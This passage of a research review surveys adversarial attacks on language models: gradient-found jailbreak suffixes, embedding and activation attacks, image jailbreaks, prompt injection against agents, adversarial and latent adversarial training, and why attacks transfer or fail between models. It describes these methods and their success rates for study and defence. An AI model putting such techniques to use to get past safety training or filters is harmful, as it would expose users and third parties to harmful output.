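$$D_S = \frac{y_S \cdot y}{\|y\|^2}$$

The dominance scores of all parts of the text add up to 1. If the suffix contributes (3, 4) and the request contributes (1, 0), the output is (4, 4). The suffix then has a score of (12 + 16)/32, or 0.875, and the request has a score of 0.125.

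Ben-Tov and colleagues compared six kinds of suffixes, including random text, formatting instructions and handwritten attacks, on 30 harmful requests. Suffixes from Zou and colleagues' search had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds. In one example, the request's influence began to fade after layer 7 and the suffix dominated after layer 15.

Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance, though something else about the strongest suffixes could explain both. The blocking experiments show that attacks depend on attention from the suffix, but not why one suffix works on more requests than another. The researchers report that suppressing the suffix's influence at least halved attack success with little loss of usefulness, which is further causal evidence of its role. They ran most of the analysis on Gemma2-2B and checked the main results on two other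 models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Changing embeddings directly

Researchers can also use representation-space attacks to measure how a model behaves in the worst case. These attacks set the vectors directly, so the measurement doesn't depend on how good the search for tokens is.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, placed freely chosen vectors after the embeddings of a request and adjusted them by gradient descent to make a target reply more likely. They set no limit on how far the vectors could move. At least 99.4% of attacks on single requests succeeded against each of four models from 2023 or earlier.

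These rates count an attack as successful if any version tried during the search worked. For Llama 2, the rate was 100% by this measure, but 68.5% if only the first version that produced the target opening counted. The main test of success was the absence of common refusal phrases, so a meaningless reply could pass.

The same method can test whether a model has lost information that its developers tried to remove. Schwinn and colleagues wrote 55 questions about the Harry Potter books and tested them on a version of Llama 2 trained to forget those books. The embedding attack recovered significantly more answers than asking the questions alone. The training had therefore hidden some of the information instead of deleting it.

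### How much control an activation gives

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured this kind of control on harmless targets. He changed the activations of the first few tokens of a random text, right after the embedding layer, to make a model continue with a particular sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence he could force in about half of the attempts followed the relation

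$$t_{\max} = \kappa f \, \frac{a}{n}$$

Here $a$ is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls, $f$ is the fraction of each activation's numbers that the attacker may change, and $n$ is the number of texts on which the same change must work. The constant $\kappa$ depends on the model. For one model with a $\kappa$ of about 128, an attacker who controls half the numbers in the activations of two tokens and attacks four texts at once should be able to force 128 × 0.5 × 2/4, or about 32 tokens.

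Fort suspected that attacks are easy when the attacker controls many more dimensions than the output has. To compare models, he calculated how many bits of input the attacker needs to fix one bit of output:

$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

where $d$ is the length of an activation, $p$ is the number of bits per number and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. In the smallest Pythia model, one activation has 512 numbers of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits. It controls 24.2 tokens of about 15.6 bits each, or 378 bits, so $\chi$ is 21.7.

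| Model | Length of activation ($d$) | Tokens controlled per activation ($\kappa$) | Input bits per output bit ($\chi$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |

If the theory were exact, $\kappa$ would rise in proportion to $d$ and $\chi$ would be the same for every model. This is roughly true within the Pythia family. But Phi-1 needs three times as many bits as the Pythia model with activations of the same length, so something other than dimension also matters.

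The attack could also control tokens far away from it. In Pythia-70M, its control didn't weaken when up to 100 tokens separated it from the target. With about 2,000 tokens in between, one activation still controlled about eight tokens.

#### Why attacks on tokens are weaker

On Pythia-70M, Fort also replaced the input tokens themselves, trying every token in the vocabulary at one position after another. Forcing one output token took about 12 replacements, and forcing four took about 33. Each output token therefore required changing roughly eight to twelve input tokens, compared with about 1/24 of one activation when attacking activations.

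The token attack, however, was at least as effective per bit. An input token and an output token carry the same number of bits, so the token attack used about 8 to 12 input bits per output bit, compared with 21.7 for the activation attack. Attacks on activations are stronger mainly because an activation has far more possible values than a token. The attacker can also follow the gradient in small steps without having to round the result to a real token. A better token search might need fewer replacements, since this one never revised earlier choices.

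#### The access these attacks need

Representation-space attacks require inserting vectors into the model, which usually means having its weights. Someone who can only send text to a commercial service can't use them. The exceptions Fort names are systems that insert retrieved documents as vectors instead of text, and models that insert images the same way, like those Carlini and colleagues attacked.

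High success rates are therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary user can do. A model that withstood unlimited changes to its embeddings would also withstand any token string of the same length, because every such string is one possible set of embeddings. The reverse doesn't follow, since there may be no string with the same effect as a successful vector.

### Adversarial training on embeddings

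Vectors also let defenders apply Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem to language models without searching through tokens. Researchers split a model into two parts, $f_\theta$ and $g_\theta$, and add the change between them:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \leq \epsilon} \; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

If $f_\theta$ only looks up embeddings, the change $\delta_i$ applies to the embeddings. If $f_\theta$ also includes the first eight layers, the change applies to the activations after layer 8. Projected gradient descent works in both cases.

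#### Better classifiers, not safer ones

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, first applied this idea to text with a single step:

$$\delta = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s)$$

where $s$ is the sequence of embeddings and $y$ is the correct label. If $g$ is (3, −4) and $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the change is (−0.3, 0.4), and the log-probability of the correct label falls by about 2.5. Unlike FGSM, which changes every number by the same amount, this step changes a number more if its gradient is larger, because the limit applies to the total length.

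A model could make such changes harmless by learning very large embeddings. A change of length 0.5 is 50% of the length of an embedding of length 1, but 0.5% of the length of an embedding of length 100. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed average and variance.

They wanted to keep the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely, not to stop attackers, who normally can't change embeddings. A variant that needs no labels, and so could also use unlabeled reviews, lowered the error rate of an LSTM on IMDB film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random changes helped less, as expected from the earlier coin-toss calculation.

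*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to transformers and to several steps. As with images, training with $K$ steps takes roughly $K$ times as long as ordinary training. The backward pass in each step can also supply the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. Ordinary adversarial training uses this gradient only at the final perturbation, while FreeLB averages it over all $K$ steps, so the model learns from weaker and stronger perturbations at once. The word "free" refers to these extra examples, since the method still takes about as much computation as other multi-step adversarial training.

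FreeLB raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and the larger RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. Adversarial training had lowered image models' accuracy on unaltered images, but it slightly improved these text models.

Zhu and colleagues call their attack strictly stronger than one on text, because it can make changes that no choice of words could produce. But a small limit on the size of the change rules out nearly all token replacements, while still allowing many vectors that nobody can type. For example, two perpendicular embeddings of length 1 are 1.41 apart, so a change of at most 0.1 can't turn one into the other. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether training on small changes protects against real strings.

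### Chat models and continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) tested this on chat models in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Mazeika and colleagues had already trained a model against token suffixes with a method called R2D2, which needed 2,570 passes through the model to produce one adversarial example. Continuous changes to the embeddings needed 20, and Xhonneux and colleagues estimated that they reduced computation over the whole training run by a factor of at least 299.

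They limited the change to each embedding to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's length. For a harmful request $x$, a safe reply $y$ and a harmful reply $\hat{y}$, the attack looks for the change $\delta$ that makes $\hat{y}$ most probable. The training program then minimizes

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x + \delta) + \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta) - \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The first term makes the safe reply more probable, and the second makes the harmful reply less probable. The last term uses ordinary conversations, with request $x_u$ and reply $y_u$, because a model trained only on the first two could end up refusing everything. The logarithm in the second term can fall without limit as the harmful reply's probability approaches zero, so the researchers stopped rewarding decreases beyond a cutoff.

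A second version of the method compares the model's probabilities with the original model's. This discourages large changes to the model and removes the need for ordinary conversations in the training data.

#### Gains against real strings

On average, training on embeddings with the first version made models considerably more robust to token suffixes and to two text attacks that produce more natural prompts. One of these two, PAIR, succeeded on 40% of requests against a version of Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2, and on 10% against the version trained on embeddings. But PAIR still often succeeded against two of the other models, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini.

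With the second version, no attack succeeded on Phi-3-mini, but the test used only 40 harmful requests to save computing time. An attack with a true success rate of 7% would still fail on all 40 about 5% of the time.

When the researchers trained the model Gemma in the same way but without the attack, it became no more robust, which supports the claim that the perturbations caused the gain. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under continuous attacks and the loss under token suffixes. The reported p-value of 0.0075 suggests that this figure comes from only about four models, all versions of Gemma, so the correlation is weak evidence about other models.

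Training with one-step attacks gave about the same robustness as training with ten-step attacks but reduced usefulness slightly more. On images, one-step training had worked only for small changes, and the changes here were also small.

#### Lost usefulness and a new surface cue

A higher limit made the models more robust but less useful. Among seven versions of Gemma, some were very robust but could no longer do the test tasks at all.

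Common tests can also miss a loss of usefulness. Many leave out the chat format, so a model that refuses nearly everything in a conversation can still score well on multiple-choice questions. Xhonneux and colleagues used the chat format and found that the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests, while their own models refused them much less often.

The refusals depended partly on grammar. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed to "Could you please tell me a story?" Most harmful requests in the training data were commands, so the model seems to have learned the command form as a cue for harm, much as earlier classifiers had learned "nobody" as a cue for contradiction. Xhonneux and colleagues saw the same tendency in their models. Grammar also affected how models responded to harmful requests, so adversarial training can make a model robust to one type of attack without teaching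 it to recognize harm in other wording.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training applies perturbations to a model's internal activations rather than to its input. According to *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), activations represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so robustness at that level may be more durable.

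Casper and colleagues proposed an untargeted form in 2024, in which the attack only raises the loss for the desired output. Xhonneux and colleagues report that it sometimes made language models more likely to forget triggers that someone had planted by poisoning the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues developed a targeted form the same year. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) writes the problem as

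$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_2 < \epsilon} \; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big) - L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \hat{y}\big)$$

The attack is optimized to raise the loss for the harmless reply $y$ and lower it for the harmful reply $\hat{y}$, and training does the opposite. Suppose the two losses are 0.5 and 4.0 without an attack, a difference of −3.5. If the attack changes them to 3.0 and 1.0, the difference is +2.0, and training adjusts the parameters to lower it. In this implementation, the attack took 16 steps and changed the embeddings and the activations at layers 8, 16 and 24.

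*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that the method needs more than 150,000 training examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. The paper instead trains the model on statements about personality. The attack pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and the training teaches it to keep disagreeing. The paper claims comparable robustness with 1,000 times fewer examples, even though none of them mention harmful requests. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes training more efficient in a different way, without updating all of the model's parameters.

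### Attacks designed for the defense

Claims that a defense works are only as reliable as the attacks used to test it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which examined defenses for image classifiers, argued that every new defense should be tested against an adaptive attack. An adaptive attack is designed after the defense is complete, with full knowledge of how it works.

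The paper also recommends measuring accuracy against the best attack for each input. If one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 5 out of ten, and another on images 4 to 8, accuracy is 50% under each attack. But an attacker who can choose between them for each image fools the classifier on eight images, so the more informative figure is 20%.

Many later evaluations didn't follow this advice. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads, notes that much academic work still tested defenses only against attacks that weren't adapted to them. Such tests give a baseline but can make a defense look stronger than it is. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that many published defenses had failed against attacks tailored to them.

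## Transfer between language models put to the test, 2024 to 2026

Starting in 2024, other researchers tested whether adversarial suffixes transfer as well as Zou and colleagues' 2023 results had suggested. They mostly found weaker transfer, with some clear exceptions. Many of the models they tested are from 2024 or earlier and are now outdated.

### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues ran Zou and colleagues' search on three sets of source models that had produced transferable suffixes in 2023: Vicuna-7B alone, Vicuna-7B with Vicuna-13B, and those two with two Guanaco models. They ran the search three times for each set and reported the mean ΔASR of the three suffixes rather than the best result. They classified the replies with Llama-Guard instead of a list of refusal phrases.

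Each search used 25 harmful requests and ran for up to 24 hours. The researchers took the requests from a shortened list because the original was repetitive: 25 of its requests contained the word "bomb". They then tested the suffixes on other models with the same requests used in the search, so the failures can't be due to unfamiliar requests.

Six of the 13 models had gone through preference training for safety, in which a model learns from judgments about which of two replies is better. The mean change in attack success rate (ΔASR) was zero for three of these six models (Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β). Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, which had no such training, but OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted the suffixes even though it also lacked this training.

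The zeros are good evidence that a typical suffix from these source models fails on the three targets, but weaker evidence that no suffix would work, because there were only nine. If one search in ten produced a suffix that transferred well, all nine searches would fail to find one about 39% of the time.

The researchers also built suffixes on the preference-trained models, one set for each of six single models and three pairs. None of the nine sets transferred consistently to other models. Suffixes built on Llama2-7B-Chat failed on Llama2-13B-Chat, and vice versa, although the two models belong to the same family.

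Some of the suffixes barely worked even on the model they were built on. The three built on Llama2-13B-Chat had a mean ΔASR of only 4.0 points on that model. Two of them produced no harmful replies, so the third must have succeeded on about three of the 25 requests. These suffixes therefore can't show much about transfer. The failures of suffixes built on Vicuna are more informative, because Vicuna itself was easy to attack.

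Zou and colleagues had reported an attack success rate of 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same search, while Meade and colleagues found a low and very variable ΔASR (change in attack success rate) on that model. The two groups used different requests and different tests of success, so the gap doesn't show that either result is wrong.

### Models that learned to refuse by imitation

Other models had learned to refuse through fine-tuning alone, by copying example replies. Meade and colleagues created one of these, DistilLlama2-7B, by training the base version of Llama 2 on conversations with replies from Llama2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, it seemed nearly as safe as the model it copied. Across five sets of harmful requests, it replied harmfully to an average of 0.20%, compared with 0.00% for Llama2-7B-Chat. Two other fine-tuned models, Saferpaca-7B and SelfAlign-7B, averaged 2.10% and 4.81%.

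The difference was much larger under attack. The search reached a high ΔASR within its first few steps on all three fine-tuned models and on Vicuna-7B, but it was slow and often failed on Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. Suffixes built on other models also transferred more often to fine-tuned models, especially Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B. The researchers considered a ΔASR of about 20% substantial for transfer, since most suffixes reached about 50% or less on the model they were built on.

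DistilLlama2-7B had therefore learned Llama2-7B-Chat's refusals but not its robustness. This doesn't prove that preference training makes a model robust. The preference-trained models came from different developers and had different training data, and they may have seen far more examples of harmful requests. Llama2-7B-Chat and DistilLlama2-7B started from the same base model, so comparing them removes some of these differences, but not the difference in data.

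Suffixes built on fine-tuned models also worked on requests not used in the search. For all four models tested, the ΔASR was higher on 25 new requests from the same list than on the original 25, and nearly as high on three other sets, including one about hate speech. These suffixes were therefore universal in Wallace and colleagues' sense.

### What the 2024 study claimed

Meade and colleagues did not dispute the 2023 measurements and replicated some of them, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, but they found little transfer to GPT-4. They gave the results on these two models little weight because OpenAI might have patched the models against known suffixes, and because nobody outside the company knew which filters or hidden instructions it had added.

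They claimed only that the search doesn't reliably find suffixes that transfer consistently, not that no suffix can transfer to a preference-trained model. They called a search unreliable if most runs fail to produce a good suffix, and transfer inconsistent if suffixes from one set of source models fail on most other models. By this definition, a suffix that works on five of 12 targets transfers inconsistently, although an attacker might be satisfied with it.

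The 2024 preprint's title included the claim that triggers are "not universal", but the title of the 2025 journal version describes the work as an investigation of transfer. The newer title fits the experiments better. The preprint's text had already made the narrower claim that triggers do not transfer reliably and consistently.

### Attacks through images

Vision-language models, like the chat models that Carlini and colleagues attacked through pixels, take both images and text as input. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image attacks on more than 40 such models. Every image jailbroke the model it was built to attack, and images built to attack eight models at once jailbroke all eight. These images had little or no effect on any model outside the set, even when the source and target shared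 a language model or an image-processing component.

The researchers then looked for cases where transfer should be easy. They took models with identical starting parameters and trained some of them on additional data. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the replies were. On the models with additional training, the image raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source model.

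More training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image built on a model after one pass through the data scored about 87.5% on that model. It scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, not far above the roughly 30% measured without an attack. In another case, the attack did not transfer at all between two models with identical starting parameters, because one had gone through a first stage of training limited to the part that connects images to the language model.

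Attacks developed on eight near-copies of a target transferred well to most targets, so similarity between models matters a great deal. But someone attacking a commercial model wouldn't normally have eight near-copies of it. Schaeffer and colleagues don't rule out transferable images, since a different search might find some.

In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024), Rando, Korevaar and colleagues attacked Chameleon, a model that converts images into tokens. One image built using ten harmful requests produced unsafe replies to 72.5% of 80 other requests, compared with 2.5% without an attack. A token string built using the same ten requests did so for 50.0%. The images did not transfer to other models.

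In one experiment on Chameleon, a small change to the model was enough to break an attack. Chameleon's step for converting images into tokens has no usable gradient, so the researchers replaced it with a small network that approximates it. Images built with one such network succeeded on 70.0% of requests while the network was in place, but on none once Chameleon used its own conversion again. With a second type of network, the rate fell only from 71.3% to 47.5%. The first set of images had apparently exploited the approximation rather than Chameleon itself.

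### Newer tests of text attacks

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested agents, models that can use tools such as email. The attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent reads and surrounds it with token strings found by Zou and colleagues' search. The attack worked in 24.1% of cases on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but attacks built on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The study tested hidden instructions rather than refusals, so it doesn't directly repeat the earlier tests.

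In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) found more transfer with a method that other researchers had designed to transfer between models. The table gives the success rates on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Target model | Built on Qwen-2.5-7B | Built on Llama-3-8B | Built on Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source model itself | 89% | 38% | 81% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6% | 10% | 10% |
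| Gemma-7B | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen2-14B | 3% | 16% | 2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 25% | 47% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4% | 11% | 3% |

These are plain success rates, not ΔASR, but compliance without an attack probably doesn't explain the results for Gemini. It complied with only 1% of the requests with suffixes from Vicuna, so most of the 20% and 22% in the other columns is probably real transfer, unless the Vicuna suffixes made Gemini refuse requests it would otherwise have answered. Success on the source model was a poor guide to transfer, since the suffixes from Llama-3-8B were the least successful on their source model but the most successful on average on other models.

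*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports transfer. Suffixes found with Zou and colleagues' search succeeded on 9% of requests to Llama-2. On GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, suffixes from another model succeeded on 15.5% and 17% of requests. The paper attributes the transfer to weaknesses the models share. But Zou and colleagues had measured a rate of 8% on GPT-4 without any suffix, using different requests, so the attack may not account for all of the 17%.

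#### Base models and their defended versions

Du and colleagues also tested suffixes from each of their three source models on a version of the same model that they had fine-tuned as a defense. The reported success rate fell to zero for all three models. The fine-tuning trained each model to steer a suffix search towards a set of rare "trap" tokens, which either fail to produce a working suffix or mark the suffix as an attack. Because this defense was meant to make suffixes fail, the result doesn't show how ordinary differences between models affect transfer.

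The 0% success rates also depend on an unusual definition of success. Du and colleagues count an attack as a failure if its suffix contains a trap token, even if the reply is harmful. When they ran the transfer method directly on the defended models, it produced 91 harmful replies in what appear to have been 300 attempts. All 91 suffixes contained a trap token, so the reported success rate was 0% instead of about 30%. This definition might suit a defender who only wants to identify attacks afterwards, but it doesn't measure how often the model gave a harmful reply.

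#### From one generation to the next

In *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, Mitra (2026) tested whether attacks on one version of Google's Gemma still worked on other versions. The attacks were prompts that presented a request in a particular way, such as role play, and sometimes encoded the text. Many were therefore readable, and none were token strings found with a gradient, so the results can't show whether nonsense suffixes transfer.

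| Target | Attacks evolved on the same model | Attacks from other generations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 59.4% | about 49–52% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 68.7% | 44–46% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 33.9% | 14–18% |

Mitra concludes that Gemma 3 was less safe than Gemma 2, on which attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time. Mitra also concludes that Gemma 4's improvements also protect it against attacks built on older versions. The models differ in size as well as generation, and each figure comes from three runs of the search.

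Mitra reports that the search added only 7 to 14 percentage points to the success rate of unmodified requests. This implies that plain requests succeed roughly 55% to 62% of the time on Gemma 3, more often than attacks transferred from other generations (44–46%). On Gemma 4, plain requests succeed about 20% to 27% of the time, which is also more often than transferred attacks. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different mixtures of requests, but the ΔASR of the transferred attacks might be close to zero.

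### How measurement changes the transfer rate

#### What counts as a success

Checking replies against a list of refusal phrases can count harmless replies as successful attacks. Du and colleagues' defense exploits this by training the model to give harmless replies that don't sound like refusals. When an attack that uses such a list to decide when to stop was run on the defended versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, a judge of the replies' content found that every apparent success was harmless.

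Rando and colleagues found that the models they used as judges sometimes labeled gibberish as harmful, so for one defended model they excluded replies with more than 15 special characters. They used separate judges for unsafe replies and refusals. For one token string, 50% of replies were judged unsafe and 60% were judged refusals, so at least 10% must have counted as both, unless one figure is wrong.

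Mitra checked a judge with 8 billion parameters against one with 70 billion on 52 replies. They agreed on 96.2% of refusals but barely agreed on harm, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15. This measure corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two judges agree on 60% of replies and would agree on 53% by chance, $\kappa$ is 0.07/0.47, or 0.15. For requests about copyright, the smaller judge labeled all the replies harmful and the larger one only half, so switching to the larger judge would have halved the success rate.

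Hofer and colleagues avoided this problem by checking what the agent had done, for instance whether it had sent the attacker's email. A program can verify this with a fixed rule, but there is no such rule for judging most harmful text.

#### The best run or the average

Suppose that researchers run a search three times and try each suffix on the same 20 requests to a target model. The suffixes succeed on eight, one and none of them, or 40%, 5% and 0%. The best run scores 40%, while the mean is

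$$\frac{40 + 5 + 0}{3} = 15\%$$

If a request counts as a success when any of the three suffixes works, the success rate is 40% or 45%, depending on whether the one request that the second suffix worked on is among the eight that the first worked on. Researchers could therefore use the same data to report an attack that transfers to nearly half of the requests or a search that usually fails.

The best suffix's success rate matters to an attacker who can try all three, though the attacker has to query the target to find out which is best. The mean is a better estimate of what one new search would achieve. Luck also tends to inflate the best score. If all three suffixes had a true success rate of 15%, the best of the three would still score about 22% on average in a test with 20 requests. Testing the chosen suffix on new requests would remove this bias.

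Zou and colleagues' 46.9% success rate for GPT-4 counted an attack as successful if any of several suffixes worked, while Meade and colleagues averaged three runs, which explains part of the disagreement between their results. Hofer and colleagues report both kinds of figure for attacks that a language model wrote directly for GPT-5. The average success rate was about 5%, but about 30% of tasks had at least one success in four attempts. At exactly 5%, four attempts could succeed on at most 20% of tasks, so the two rates must be rounded or counted differently.

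#### The choice of target models

One vulnerable target can greatly raise the average success rate. In Du and colleagues' test, suffixes from Vicuna-13B succeeded on an average of 16% of requests to the four open target models, but the average falls to 5.3% without Yi-1.5-9B. Suffixes would also look far more transferable in a test on Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B than in a test on Llama 2 and Gemma.

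*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* calls transfer "empirically well-established", while Meade and colleagues call it inconsistent. Both descriptions are consistent with an attack that transfers between some pairs of models but fails between many others.

#### Filters around the model

A filter can hide a successful attack from anyone who sees only the final reply. Du and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on suffixes from the transfer method. The filter cut the success rate from 81% to 1% on Vicuna-13B, but only from 89% to 83% on Qwen-2.5-7B. The effect of a filter therefore also depends on the suffixes.

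Someone testing a commercial service might see the 1% and conclude that the suffix doesn't transfer to the model, although the model never received it. If the company later changed the filter, the same suffix could start to work even if the model stayed the same. A company can also block particular strings after researchers publish them, which would make an attack seem to weaken over time. Tests on open models avoid these problems, but they can't show how well an attack works against a commercial system with all its safeguards.

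## Explanations of why transfer fails, 2025 to 2026

Differences in measurement explain only part of the disagreement about transfer. Many attacks do fail on other models, and since 2025 several groups have tried to explain why. They mostly studied open models from 2025 or earlier, so their results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

### The same function through different representations

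In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation for why adversarial images transfer between classifiers, and some text attacks transfer between chat models, but image attacks on vision-language models almost never transfer. They proposed that data-space attacks can transfer, but that representation-space attacks can transfer only if the two models arrange their activations in nearly the same way.

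Their proof uses a simple network A, which turns an input $x$ into an activation $\phi(x)$ and adds up its numbers with weights $w$. Network B multiplies the same activation by the inverse of a matrix $Q$ and has weights that compensate for this:

$$f_A(x) = w \cdot \phi(x), \qquad f_B(x) = (Q^{\top} w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The matrix and its inverse cancel out, so the two networks give the same output for every input, including adversarial ones.

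A change $\delta$ added directly to the activation raises A's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and B's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, which is usually a different amount. Gupta and colleagues give $w^{\top}Q = w^{\top}$ as the condition for equal effects. When this condition holds, every activation change transfers fully, although a particular change could transfer fully without it.

Suppose model A has activation (1, 1) and weights (3, 4), so its output is 7. Model B rotates the activation by 90 degrees to (1, −1) and has weights (4, −3), so its output is also 7. If an attacker alters the input so that A's activation becomes (2, 1), B's becomes (1, −2), and both outputs rise to 10. If the attacker instead adds (0.6, 0.8) directly to A's activation, A's output rises by 5, the largest increase possible from a change of length 1. Adding the same vector to B's activation changes B's output by 2.4 − 2.4,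 or 0.

#### Random rotations in 4,096 dimensions

Gupta and colleagues then worked out what happens if $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection. They defined the transfer ratio $R$ as the effect on B divided by the effect on A. For the activation change that works best on A,

$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. This ratio behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so with $H$ dimensions each square averages $1/H$, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $1/\sqrt{H}$.

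With 4,096 dimensions, a common activation length in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the standard deviation is 1/64, or 0.016. The average size of the ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \times 4096}} \approx 0.012$$

A change that raises A's output by 5 would therefore move B's by about 0.06 on average, and half of the time in the wrong direction. In two dimensions, the average ratio would be 0.64. Large ratios are extremely unlikely in high dimensions:

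$$\Pr(|R| \geq t) \leq 2\,e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$$

For $t = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $2e^{-20.5}$, so the chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over is below 3 in a billion.

The researchers acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a rotation. Networks trained on similar data may also be more alike than a random rotation would make them, so these figures describe an extreme case.

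### Tests on trained models

In the first test, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting points. They looked for a single change that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another, and applied it either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four layers. The pixel changes fooled other networks about as often as they fooled the source networks, or slightly less often. The activation changes rarely transferred, except sometimes at the earliest layer, where the networks' activations may not have diverged as much.

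The pixel changes were large, with limits of 0.25 to 1.0 per value. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit was about eight times the usual 8/255. Changes this large could contain visible parts of the target class, which would help them transfer for a reason unrelated to the proof.

For language models, the researchers used soft prompts. They placed 80 freely adjustable vectors before the embeddings of a harmful request, optimized the vectors on one model, and then inserted them into other models with activations of the same length. The eight models formed three groups by activation length. Even within a group, the vectors almost never worked on a model other than the one they were optimized on.

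The attack was also unreliable on its source models. Its results varied widely over five runs, which the researchers say limits their conclusions. They didn't test token suffixes on the same eight models, and instead cited Zou and colleagues' 2023 transfer results for comparison.

The researchers tested suffixes on 16 vision-language models. Each model combines an image encoder with a language model through a projector, which converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process. The researchers built each suffix on two models and tried it on the other 14, without any image. A single suffix could succeed on every request to one target and on none to another. Earlier image attacks on models from the same collection had transferred little or not at all, even when built on eight models at once.

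These results show that text attacks can transfer where image attacks fail, but the test conditions favored text attacks. Suffixes seemed to transfer better to targets that contained the same language model as the sources, while sharing an image encoder made little difference. Earlier research suggests that turning a language model into a vision-language model can undo some of its safety training, so the targets may have been fairly easy to attack.

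### When activation changes do transfer

If transfer depends on how models arrange their activations, soft prompts should transfer between models with similar arrangements. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved it at several points during training, producing 13 closely related versions. Soft prompts built on one version consistently worked on others, often as well as on the one they were built on.

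The average cosine similarity between two models' activations on the same 100 texts was above 0.9 for any two of the 13 versions and below 0.05 for models that different developers had trained independently.

They also used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how each model's activations for different texts relate to each other. If $A$ and $B$ contain the two models' activations, with one text per row, their formula is

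$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{Tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\text{Tr}(KK)\,\text{Tr}(LL)}}, \qquad K = AA^{\top}, \quad L = BB^{\top}$$

Rotating a model's activations doesn't change CKA. Suppose one model gives two texts the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a rotated copy gives them (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The average cosine similarity is 0, but CKA is 1. According to the proof, an activation change built on one of these models could fail completely on the other. The measurements fit this, since CKA reached 0.99 for some pairs of independent models and exceeded 0.99 for the 13 versions. Cosine similarity is therefore a better guide than CKA to whether an activation change will transfer.

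In vision-language models, the projector seems to prevent attacks from transferring. No two models represented the same images similarly just after the projector, but models that contained the same language model did by the last layer. Attacks transferred when the researchers directly adjusted the vectors after the projector. An attacker who can only submit images can't adjust those vectors directly.

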